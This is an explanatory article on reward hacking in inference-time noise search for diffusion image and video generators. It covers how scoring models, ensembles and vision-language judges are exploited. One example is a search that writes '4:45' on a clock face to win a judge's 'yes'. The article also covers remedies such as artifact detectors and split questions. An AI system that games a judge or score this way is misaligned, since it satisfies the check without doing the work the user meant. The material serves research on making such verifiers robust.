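# Reward hacking when searching for better images and videos from diffusion models

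## How searching over noise works and how a score can mislead it

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and video generators such as Google's Veo 3 work this way. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, and some pictures are better than others, so generating many and keeping the best one can improve the result without retraining the model. Doing this automatically requires a score, which usually comes from a second neural network that rates images. That network rates some images too highly, and a search over enough starting noises will find and return those images. The score then rises while the picture fails to improve or gets worse. Machine learning researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking.

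### From noise to image

A digital image is a long list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025) treats generation as drawing at random from a probability distribution over these lists. For the prompt "a dog", images that look like dogs have high probability, and no single image is the correct answer. Nobody can write this distribution down, but drawing Gaussian noise is easy, so the model learns to turn noise into images. Its developers blend real images with noise in various proportions and train the network to predict the direction from each blend back to a clean image.

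Generation starts from pure noise. A program called a sampler runs the network, moves the noisy image a short distance in the predicted direction, and repeats. In the simplest version, the Euler method, one step is

x_next = x + h · u(x, t)

where x is the current noisy image, u is the predicted direction at time t, and h is the step size, which is 1/30 for a sampler that takes 30 steps. Most large generators do this on a compressed version of the image and decode it into pixels at the end. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the process as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail.

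The Euler step above approximates an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and adds no randomness, so the only random part of an ODE sampler is its starting noise. Other samplers follow a stochastic differential equation (SDE), adding a little fresh noise at every step and adjusting the direction to compensate. In theory, as Lai and colleagues explain, both kinds pass through the same distribution of noisy images at every moment, so with an exact network they would produce the same distribution of images. Strictly speaking, a model that follows an ODE is a flow model, but many writers use "diffusion model" for both.

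Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. With an ODE sampler, the seed determines the starting noise, which determines the finished image as long as the model, prompt and sampler settings stay the same. With an SDE sampler, the image also depends on the noise added at each step. A user who likes the picture from seed 17 can therefore reuse that seed to make the same picture again.

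The starting noise strongly affects the image, including properties that the prompt names. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) rendered five prompts containing words such as "dark", "bright" or "saturated" from 32 different noises each, and the named property still varied widely from one noise to the next. But a noise that gives good results in one model does not carry over to others. When two models rendered the same noises and each model's images were ranked on eight simple statistics, such as brightness and contrast, the average absolute correlation between the two models' rankings was only 0.07. Identical rankings would give 1.

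### Previews

At every step the network's prediction also gives an estimate of the finished image, which Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, call a preview. The arithmetic is short. In a common type of flow model the noisy image is a mixture,

x = (1 − σ) · image + σ · noise,

where σ falls from 1 to 0 during generation. The network predicts v = noise − image, which is the direction u of the Euler step with its sign reversed. Subtracting σ · v from x cancels the noise and leaves the image:

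preview = x − σ · v.

The sampler has to run the network at that step anyway, so the preview costs only the decoding into pixels.

Early previews are blurry because a very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, and the network predicts their average, weighted by how likely each one is. The layout is often still visible. Fan and colleagues tested when the outcome is settled, using a ten-step SDE sampler on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They made groups of six pictures that differed only in the noise at one chosen step, and an automatic checker judged whether each finished picture had the objects the prompt asked for. Changing the noise at one of the first two steps altered the verdict far more often than changing it at steps four to seven, so a picture that ends with five bananas instead of four has usually gone wrong near the beginning.

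Predicting the outcome from a preview is harder, because scoring models learn from finished images and their ratings of blurry ones are unreliable. The same study tested ImageReward, a widely used scoring model, on pairs of candidates for prompts that specified a number of objects. In each pair, only one candidate ended up with the right number. ImageReward scored that candidate higher in 72% of pairs when it rated finished images, but in 52% when it rated previews from step 8 of 40. Guessing would give 50%.

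### Why other noises help when more steps do not

The obvious way to spend more computing time on an image is to take more denoising steps. This helps at first because smaller steps follow the path that the equation describes more closely. But the network learned the direction imperfectly, and smaller steps don't remove the errors this causes. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that gains typically flatten after a few dozen steps, and they used 30 for FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. Extra steps also mostly render the picture a seed leads to more accurately, rather than correct mistakes in its content, such as the wrong number of bananas.

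Each noise leads to a different image, so trying more noises gives more chances of a good image. Ma and colleagues measured the benefit with FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. They generated candidates from random noises, chose among them with a combination of three scoring models, and had a separate model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, grade the chosen image out of 100. The average grade was 84.29 without search, 85.17 after 4 search iterations, 86.42 after 16 and 88.08 after 64.

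Most of the gain was in what the pictures showed, not in how well they were rendered. With 64 iterations, the grade for accuracy to the prompt rose from 89.35 to 93.83 and the grade for originality from 67.58 to 75.38. The grade for visual quality rose only from 93.00 to 93.57, and internal consistency did not change. One would expect this if the model already renders most noises competently and the search chooses among the resulting images. The grader is also a model and makes errors, so these grades are evidence of improvement but don't directly measure what people would think.

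### Verifiers, best-of-N and the cost of a search

The verifier is the scoring function that steers a search. It takes an image, and usually the prompt, and returns a number. Many verifiers are neural networks that predict human preferences or estimate how well an image matches a text, but a verifier can also be a simple rule, such as the average brightness of the pixels.

The simplest search is best-of-N, or random search:

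1. Draw N independent starting noises.
2. Run the sampler to the end on each of them.
3. Score the N finished images with the verifier.
4. Return the image with the highest score.

Researchers usually measure the compute a search uses by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which is the number of times the generator network runs. A sampler that needs one evaluation per step uses 30 NFE for a 30-step image. Best-of-64 with that sampler uses 30 × 64 = 1,920 NFE to return one image, the amount Ma and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

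NFE is convenient for comparing searches, but it omits some of the computation. Kim and Lee count one evaluation per denoising step and exclude decoding into pixels, scoring, and the extra network passes that many samplers make to strengthen the prompt's influence. Some samplers also need more than one evaluation per step. Heun's method, for instance, needs two because it makes a provisional Euler step, runs the network again at the new position, and averages the two directions. Two searches with the same NFE can therefore take quite different amounts of time, especially if one uses a slow verifier.

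### How taking the maximum favours errors

A verifier does not measure exactly what a user wants. The user may want a picture that follows the prompt, looks good and differs from the last ten, but the verifier returns a single number based on patterns in its training data.

Ma and colleagues began with an artificial case, using the final evaluation measures themselves as verifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Results on those measures improved substantially as the search grew, which shows that search can find better noises when the score is right. They present the experiment only as a proof of concept, and it does not help users, who have no such verifier.

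For any real verifier, the score of an image is the sum of two parts:

score = true quality + error.

The error is positive when the verifier overrates the image and negative when it underrates it. Here are four invented candidates for one prompt:

| Candidate | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | −0.8 | 6.2 |
| B | 6.0 | +0.1 | 6.1 |
| C | 5.0 | +1.9 | 6.9 |
| D | 4.0 | −1.2 | 2.8 |

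The search returns C because it has the highest score, 6.9, but A was the best picture. The average quality of the four is 5.5, so in this case a random pick would on average have done better than the search. The verifier's four errors add up to zero, so it is not biased overall. The problem comes from picking the highest score, because an image can get that score by being good or by being overrated, and the winner is often some of each.

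How much harm this does depends on the errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The winner of best-of-64 will then score about 3.3 points above the mean on average, with half of that coming from real quality and half from error. With a perfect verifier, the search would have found an image about 2.3 points better than the mean. The errors therefore lose part of the possible gain, but the search still improves quality and continues to do so slowly as N grows.

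Rare large errors do more harm as the search grows. Suppose one seed in a hundred produces a defect that the verifier rewards so heavily that the defective image always wins. The chance that at least one candidate has the defect is about 4% with 4 candidates, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256. A small search therefore usually finds a better image, but a large enough one usually returns a defective image. The winning score can't be used to detect this change, because adding candidates to a pool never lowers its maximum score.

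Experiments with language models show this rise and fall directly. When *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the accuracy of the selected answers first rose with N and then declined. Images seldom have a known answer to check against. The closest parallel in the work of Ma and colleagues comes from ImageNet, where they selected the images that a classifier assigned most confidently to the requested class. Past a certain amount of search, a measure that compares the whole set of generated images with real ones suddenly got worse, although the classifier-based score kept improving. The individual pictures had not deteriorated, since a separate measure of their realism continued to rise, but a measure of how much of the variety in real images they covered fell.

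### Verifier hacking and the forms it takes

In January 2025, Ma and colleagues named this loss of variety "verifier hacking", by analogy with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and traced it to two causes. The classifier judged each picture without regard to the rest of the set, and random search drew from all possible noises, so it converged quickly on whatever the classifier overrated. They also applied the term to verifiers that favor beauty over how well the image matches the prompt, or the reverse. Later work adopted it, including *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025), which uses it for any search that fits a verifier's biases instead of finding better images.

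Reward hacking also occurs when developers train a generator to raise a score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper about such training, defines reward hacking as scores going up while people judge the images to be worse. Unlike training, search leaves the generator unchanged and affects only which of its outputs the user sees.

Verifier hacking takes several forms:

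- The picture departs from the prompt, as when a verifier for visual appeal selects an attractive image that lacks requested details, a risk that *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) points out.
- The outputs come to resemble one another, because they all come from the narrow range of images that the verifier scores highest.
- The image passes the judge's test by a literal trick, for example by showing the written word "bicycle" where the prompt asked for a bicycle.
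- The pixels stop looking natural, as in the gradient-based searches that *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) examines, where fine-grained noise raises the score and ruins the picture.
- In a video, movement fades, because a clip in which almost nothing happens can still score well for sharp and consistent frames.

Which of these a user meets depends partly on how the search works. There are three main ways to search:

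- Selecting finished outputs means generating complete images from many noises and keeping the one with the highest score, as best-of-N does.
- Resampling during denoising means advancing several partly denoised images together, dropping those with low scores along the way and copying those with high scores; *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) is a recent example.
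- Optimizing the noise by gradient means calculating how a small change in the noise would change the score, and then adjusting the noise in the direction that raises it.

Best-of-N can return only images that the unmodified model would make from some ordinary noise. Ma and colleagues say this is why their searches shifted the balance between beauty and accuracy without wrecking individual images. Gradient optimization lacks this limit, because repeated adjustments can turn the starting noise into something unlike the Gaussian noise the model was trained on. In their gradient experiments, Ma and colleagues rescaled the noise after each update to keep its overall size normal.

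## Choosing and combining scoring models

The images that a search overrates depend on the verifier, so choosing a verifier comes before choosing a search method. Most text-to-image searches use one or more of a few public scoring models. These models differ in their inputs and training data, and these differences explain many of their errors.

### Scores for matching the prompt and for appearance

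Many scoring models start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for a text. Images and texts that belong together get similar embeddings. CLIPScore uses this similarity directly:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIPScore is a reasonable measure of whether the right things are in the picture but a poor measure of how well the picture is made, so a search that uses it can return a badly made image with the right contents.

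The LAION aesthetic score has the opposite gap, because it ignores the prompt. LAION, which publishes very large image datasets, wanted to pick out the good-looking pictures in a collection of billions. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the first version as a linear model fitted to 5,000 AI-generated images that people had rated from 1 to 10 for how much they liked them. The model multiplies each number in an image's CLIP embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A good-looking picture of a lake therefore gets the same score whether the user asked for a lake or a bus.

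The LAION score also reflects particular tastes. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (2026), an audit of the LAION model, found that it rates realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists highest. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that the model gives disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. On the report's own aesthetic benchmark, the rank correlation between the LAION score and human ratings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of that disagreement may reflect a difference in taste between the two groups of raters, but a search with this verifier still returns what the LAION raters would have liked.

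### Scores trained on human choices

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 come from comparisons. People look at images made for the same prompt and say which they prefer, and developers train a network to give the preferred image the higher score. A common way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 1.2 from one network can't be compared with 1.2 from another.

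The four models differ in their starting network and their data:

- ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network for images and text. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, give its training set as 137,000 comparisons. The annotators considered agreement with the prompt, appearance and harmlessness.
- PickScore starts from CLIP. Its data are choices that users of an online image generator made between the pictures it offered them.
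- HPSv2 also starts from CLIP and uses a larger mixture of preference datasets.
- HPSv3 adds high-quality real images to the generated ones, so its training covers a wider range of quality.

*HPSv3* (2025) compares how often each model agrees with human choices on four test sets. Guessing would give 50%.

| Test set | CLIP | LAION aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
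| ImageReward's | 57.1 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| PickScore's | 60.8 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2's | 65.1 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPSv3's | 48.6 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 has the highest accuracy of these six models on every test set, but its lead depends heavily on whose data the test uses. It is 11 points ahead of the next model in the table on its own test set but 1 point ahead on ImageReward's, where its rankings still differ from people's about a third of the time.

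The LAION score predicts 76.8% of people's choices in HPSv2's test set without using the prompt, which is better than ImageReward does with it. Appearance alone must therefore account for most of those choices. A network can learn to predict them well while giving little weight to whether the picture matches the prompt.

Preference models are also unreliable when a user wants an ugly image. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of several of these scorers, cites earlier work that found reward models give unattractive images lower scores even when the prompt asks for them. Someone who wants a badly lit, out-of-focus snapshot may get better results from a single random seed than from a search with one of these verifiers.

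### Matching the verifier to the prompts

Ma and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring model matters on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark whose prompts combine objects with colours, shapes, materials, positions and numbers. They made two images for each of 1,800 prompts, running best-of-64 with FLUX.1-dev for every image, using 1,920 NFE each time. They tested the LAION aesthetic score, CLIPScore, ImageReward and an ensemble of all three, then measured accuracy from 0 to 1 with the benchmark's own graders.

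| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| LAION aesthetic | 0.762 | 0.512 | 0.583 | 0.259 | 0.616 | 0.347 |
| CLIPScore | 0.801 | 0.572 | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.646 | 0.370 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

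Searching for the highest aesthetic score lowered texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583. The search used 64 times the compute to produce an image that was less likely to show the right materials than one from a random seed. Ma and colleagues explain that the aesthetic score often favours highly stylized images that depart from the prompt. With ImageReward, the same amount of search raised texture accuracy to 0.736.

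The benchmark may have given ImageReward a small advantage. It grades colour, shape and texture with a model from the BLIP family, and ImageReward is built on BLIP, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. But ImageReward also came first on the spatial and numeracy prompts, which the benchmark grades with UniDet, a separate object detector.

It also beat the ensemble in all six categories, although the ensemble contained it.

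### How rank averaging works

An ensemble needs to put its members' scores on a common scale. The LAION score runs from 0 to 10, CLIPScores for reasonable images lie mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and ImageReward scores can be negative. Ma and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates separately under each scoring model, averaged each candidate's three ranks with equal weight, and kept the candidate with the best average.

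Here is an invented example with three candidates. The rank, with 1 as the best, is in brackets.

| Image | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 (1) | 0.66 (3) | 0.5 (3) | 2.33 |
| B | 6.1 (2) | 0.74 (2) | 1.2 (1) | 1.67 |
| C | 5.7 (3) | 0.80 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 2.00 |

A search with the aesthetic score alone returns A, which matches the prompt worst, and a search with CLIPScore alone returns C, the least attractive. The rank average returns B, which never ranks below second. Adding the raw scores would also select B here, but it would put C last. Aesthetic scores in this group differ by up to 0.9 and CLIPScores by only 0.14, so the aesthetic score would dominate the total.

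Ranks also discard the size of the gaps between scores. ImageReward separates B from C by 0.1 and C from A by 0.6, but each gap counts as one place. The result can also depend on images that have no chance of winning. Suppose the search draws two more candidates, D with scores of 5.5, 0.77 and 0.9, and E with 5.4, 0.76 and 0.8. Both lie between B and C on CLIPScore, so B drops from second to fourth on that metric. B's average rank becomes 2.33 while C's stays at 2.00, so the search now returns C.

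Equal weighting explains why the ensemble did worse than ImageReward on T2I-CompBench. The benchmark grades only how well an image matches its prompt, but a third of the ensemble's average comes from the aesthetic score, which indicates almost nothing about that match. For example, among 64 candidates, an image that ranks first on both CLIPScore and ImageReward but 50th on the aesthetic score has an average rank of 17.3. It loses to an image that ranks 10th, 10th and 5th, which averages 8.3. A scoring model harms the ensemble even more if it tends to rank worse matches higher, as the aesthetic score did on texture.

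The same scorer can help when the user cares about appearance. On DrawBench, where the grader also considered originality and visual quality, the ensemble did better than ImageReward. A user can adapt the method to a task by leaving out irrelevant scorers or giving them less weight.

### The same comparison on autoregressive generators

Two later studies compared verifiers on autoregressive image generators. Unlike diffusion models, which remove noise from a starting image, these generators build an image from discrete units called tokens, predicting each token or group of tokens from the earlier ones. The scoring models are the same, so the studies are useful evidence about verifiers, but the gains may differ in size for diffusion models.

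In October 2025, *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* reported a best-of-195 search with the generator Infinity-2B on an updated version of T2I-CompBench. In April 2026, Gao and colleagues tested eight verifiers with FlexTok, which produces tokens from coarse content to fine detail. They used beam search, which scores partial images and continues only the best. Their benchmark, GenEval, checks objects, colours, counts and positions, and its results are percentages.

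| Verifier | Infinity texture | Infinity spatial | FlexTok counting | FlexTok position | FlexTok overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.61 | 0.26 | 59 | 16 | 57 |
| LAION aesthetic | 0.58 | 0.23 | 50 | 13 | 59 |
| CLIPScore | 0.70 | 0.26 | 63 | 20 | 63 |
| PickScore | – | – | 70 | 12 | 61 |
| HPSv2 | – | – | 74 | 16 | 66 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 0.27 | 71 | 27 | 67 |
| Ensemble | 0.70 | 0.29 | 74 | 17 | 67 |

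The Infinity results largely repeat those from FLUX.1-dev. Searching for higher aesthetic scores again lowered texture accuracy, and ImageReward beat a three-member ensemble of the same kind on colour, shape and texture. The ensemble was slightly ahead on spatial prompts, though none of these scorers did well on them. LLaVA-OneVision, a much larger model that answers questions about images, scored 0.36 on spatial prompts, but it took 500 milliseconds per image, compared with 25 for ImageReward.

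In Gao and colleagues' test, an ensemble of all eight verifiers tied with ImageReward overall but did much worse on position (17% against 27%). Among the ensemble's members, PickScore and the aesthetic score had each done worse on position than no search, and HPSv2 had made no difference. The ensemble also had the best average rank when they compared searches on every verifier's score. That result is partly to be expected, because most of those scores came from the ensemble's own members.

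Gao and colleagues also ran the search with the benchmark's own grader as the verifier, which raised the overall result to 76%. So the generator could produce considerably better images than the ones the ordinary verifiers selected.

CLIPScore did reasonably well in both tests, but it becomes unreliable under heavy search. Gao and colleagues ran a CLIPScore-guided search on 300 captions of everyday photographs. When the search compared candidates at 256 points instead of 64, CLIPScore (multiplied by 100) rose from 98 to 111, but the average ImageReward score of the same images fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

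### Errors that scoring models share

Averaging works best when the scorers make different mistakes. An image that one scorer overrates then gets middling ranks from the others, as A did in the example. If every scorer overrates the same image, it ranks high on all of them and is selected.

The effect is easy to calculate for averaged scores, and rank averages behave in a similar way. If each of k verifiers has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average has an error variance of

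ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as k grows. If they are correlated, the variance never falls below ρ. In the earlier best-of-64 example, where quality and error varied equally, selecting with a single verifier improved real quality by about 1.7 points, compared with 2.3 for a perfect verifier. Using three verifiers with independent errors raises the gain to 2.0. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 1.8 with three verifiers and can't exceed about 1.9 however many are added.

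Scoring models are likely to make correlated errors. In Ma and colleagues' ensemble, the aesthetic score and CLIPScore use image embeddings from the same CLIP network, so neither can detect a defect that the embedding leaves out. PickScore and HPSv2 are also fine-tuned from CLIP. Preference models also learn from similar human choices, so they share any biases in those choices.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and another preference model called MPS all gave higher scores to more attractive faces. The study used a network to edit portraits, then scored the results with the neutral caption "a photo of a face". Many preference models start from CLIP, but CLIP did not have this bias, so the study attributes it to training on human preferences. An ensemble of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 would therefore push a search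 for "a tired nurse" towards a more attractive nurse, and the agreement between the three scores would make the choice look well supported.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used different reward models to build training data for two image inpainting generators, which fill in a missing part of a picture, and evaluated the results with public reward models and GPT-4. One generator scored well on the public reward models when trained on data built with HPSv2, but GPT-4 mostly rated the PickScore version higher. The study suggests that HPSv2 and many of the public models share biases, which made the HPSv2 version look better than it was. Data from an ensemble of reward models did better with GPT-4, ranking first or second in three of four evaluations. Averaging evidently removed some of the individual models' biases, but it would not have removed a bias they all shared.

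An ensemble should therefore combine models that started from different networks and were trained on different kinds of data. ImageReward and an object detector are a more varied pair than PickScore and HPSv2, even though the second pair may agree more often.

### What reward models overrate

The most detailed evidence on shared errors comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers generate images, score them and adjust the generator to make high-scoring images more likely, hundreds or thousands of times. This optimizes for high scores far more strongly than best-of-N does, and reveals scoring errors that might rarely appear in a small search.

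Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, with several rewards. Training on HPSv2 produced striking but oversaturated colours. Training on the object detector Grounding DINO produced simple scenes with the objects in plain view. Under every reward, the images contained structural defects such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training more stable, but the defects remained.

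To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had judged only one to be free of artifacts. A useful scorer should give that image the higher score. The accuracies below count a tie as half correct.

| Scoring model | Accuracy on artifact pairs |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic | 42% |
| ORM (a language model trained to check images against prompts) | 56% |
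| HPSv2 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 58% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

HPSv2 performed close to chance at picking the image without the defect, and the aesthetic score favored the defective image more often than not. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave both images the same score, because they still count an object with a bent frame or an extra leg as that object. These results apply to search as well as training because they only measure how the models score finished images. Averaging HPSv2, Grounding DINO and the aesthetic score will not reliably reject images with defects such as a six-fingered hand.

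Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect unrealistic artifacts in images. Its score is the probability that a general vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains such artifacts. The researchers used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically. When they trained the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone, its realism score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.547 to 0.475. When they trained it on both HPSv2 and ArtifactReward, the score rose to 0.661.

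Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found other defects when they trained FLUX.2-dev in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. FLUX.2-dev is a flow model, so it is closer to the generators in most noise searches. Their reward already combined a preference model with checks for requested content and unwanted additions. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found two recurring problems. Some images contained unrequested garbled text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. Others had become more like photographs, even where the prompt named a storybook illustrator's style.

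### Adding an artifact detector to a search

If a detector is added to the ensemble as another member, it contributes only one rank among several, so the search can still select a defective image that has excellent scores from the other members. The detector can also rank an empty scene highly because it contains nothing that could go wrong.

Ban and colleagues compared this kind of addition with a veto. Under the veto, an image with a detected defect loses any positive preference reward:

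new reward = reward − v · max(reward, 0)

where v is 1 if a detector finds a defect and 0 otherwise. A reward of +1.2 becomes 0 and a reward of −0.4 stays as it is. An image earns nothing extra for passing. With PickScore as the preference model, the version trained with the veto beat the original FLUX.2-dev in 57% of comparisons, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The version that added the detector's result to the reward won only 42%. With Ban and colleagues' own preference model, the figures were 63% and 53%.

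However, the detectors did not raise the overall win rate. Training without any detector had done about equally well, with win rates of 58% and 64%. The version with the veto won more often because of accurate content and clean text, and less often because of composition.

A best-of-N search can do the equivalent by discarding flagged candidates and choosing among the rest. If B in the earlier example had a duplicated hand, the search would return C. The detector should apply only where the defect conflicts with the prompt, since a user who asks for a surreal creature may want extra limbs. Ban and colleagues used a language model to decide this for each prompt.

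A detector that misses some defects mostly delays the problem. Suppose, as before, that one seed in a hundred gives a defect that always wins. If the detector catches four in five of these defects, the chance that a defective image wins falls from 47% to 12% with 64 candidates, and from 92% to 40% with 256. The remaining defects are those that neither the verifier nor the detector penalizes, and a larger search will find more of them.

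Both studies tested their detectors only in reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, so its candidates would probably have fewer defects than the trained models' images, and a detector would help less. The detector in Hong and colleagues' study has 7 billion parameters, the same size as LLaVA-OneVision, which took half a second per image. At that speed, running the detector on all 64 candidates could add around half a minute. It takes less time to rank the candidates with fast scorers first, then check them with the detector from the top down and return the first one that passes.

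## Using a vision-language model as the judge

ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and replies in text, one question. Such a model can also serve as the entire verifier. It can check things that CLIPScore and the preference models judge badly, such as an exact number of objects or the time on a clock, and the user can change what it checks by changing the question. The search then rewards whatever satisfies the question as worded, so a loophole in the wording is an error in the verifier.

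### Ratings, yes-or-no questions and comparisons

The most direct approach is to ask the model for a rating. *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a prompt, an image and a scale on which 9 or 10 means that every requested element is present and correct, and 3 or 4 means a weak connection to the prompt. The judge replies with a sentence or two of reasoning, a yes or no, and a whole number up to 10.

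A yes-or-no question can give a finer score. Before it writes a word, the network assigns every possible next word a raw score called a logit. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, used these logits directly:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of "yes" − logit of "no")))

The reward is 0.5 if the logits are equal, 0.88 if "yes" leads by 2, and 0.98 if it leads by 4. Two images that would both get the answer "yes" can therefore have different scores. VQAScore, a common measure of how well an image matches its prompt, also uses the probability of "yes", in answer to a fixed question about whether the figure shows the prompt.

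Sabour and colleagues tested this kind of judge on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts covering areas including style, world knowledge, logical reasoning and written text. They used Skywork-VL Reward to assess whether the prompt was a correct caption for the image. Choosing among 256 candidates per prompt raised FLUX.1-dev's average score from 61.8% to 73.8%, as graded by a different vision-language model. Its logical reasoning score rose from 24.1% to 45.2%.

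The judge can also compare two images directly and pick the one that matches the prompt better. *GenArena* (2026) found that these comparisons agreed with human choices more often than separate scores for each image did, for image generation, image editing and video. They were also more consistent when the same judge repeated the task five times.

When a judge compares images, their order can affect its answer. *SANA 1.5* (2025) reports that two existing models strongly favoured whichever images came first, even after shuffling. It therefore trains a small judge to answer yes or no for each image separately. Images then compete in pairs in a tournament. If only one image in a pair gets a "yes", it wins. If both get the same answer, the one with the more confident answer wins. Another remedy is to ask about each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and count only a preference that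 appears both times. This doubles the number of calls to the judge.

### The clock case

Sabour and colleagues also used their yes-or-no reward in a search that follows the reward's gradient to alter the image during denoising. A second network jumps ahead to a nearly finished image for the judge to rate. For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", which the unmodified generator got wrong, they asked the judge "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced a clock with the text "4:45" written on its face instead of setting the hands to that time, and the judge gave it a high reward.

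According to Sabour and colleagues, an image can get an undeserved "yes" in two ways. It can satisfy the question literally without doing what the user meant. The clock does this, since 4:45 does appear on it, and a hurried person might accept it too. The image can also be an adversarial example, whose details push the network towards a wrong answer that a person would see nothing to justify.

The two problems need different remedies. A more precise question can exclude written digits, but rewording may not correct an error in how the network processes pixels. A second judge is more useful against adversarial images, since an image that exploits one network's errors may not fool another. It helps less with an ambiguous question, which both judges may interpret the same way. Adversarial images are mainly a risk for gradient searches. Best-of-N is still vulnerable to literal tricks, because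 it will select a clock with digits on its face if the generator draws one.

Sabour and colleagues first tried adding conditions to the question to make it as explicit as possible and rule out specific tricks. Their question for UniGenBench++, for example, told the judge to answer no if the image was blurry or pixelated. This worked when there were only a few tricks to exclude. With four or more conditions, it became hard to tell what the judge's answer depended on, and the search got stuck on images that small changes could not improve. One likely reason is that a single answer gives little credit for partial progress. If an image breaks three conditions and a change fixes one, the correct answer is still no.

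Splitting the question into parts was more reliable. For the clock, the reward was the sum of the scores for three questions: whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12. Written digits no longer help, because every question is about a hand. Moving one hand to the right place also raises the reward even while the others are wrong. With these questions, the search produced clocks that showed the right time.

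This repair has limits too. Each image now needs three calls to the judge instead of one. Adding the scores also lets strong answers make up for a weak one. A clock that scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 on the three questions beats one that scores 0.65 on each, by 2.00 to 1.95, although it probably has a hand in the wrong place. The questions also cover only what their writer thought of. None of the three rules out a fourth hand, or digits scrawled across a clock whose hands are correct. Sabour and colleagues describe what worked on individual prompts and do not count failures, so their results don't show how often a bad image still gets through.

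### When many images share the top rating

Whole-number ratings often fail to separate the best candidates. In Rawal and colleagues' experiments, two or more candidates tied for the highest score on over 80% of prompts, and 20 or more tied on about 30% of prompts.

Once a search reliably finds an image with the highest rating the judge gives for a prompt, adding candidates barely helps. Suppose one seed in ten gives an image that the judge rates 9, and no seed gives a 10. A search with 8 candidates finds at least one 9 in 57% of cases. With 64 candidates it almost always finds one and has about six to choose from, and with 256 it has about 26. These images tie, so the search returns one at random or whichever came first, and on average the user gets a typical image rated 9. Going from 64 to 256 candidates therefore takes four times as much compute and makes almost no difference to the result.

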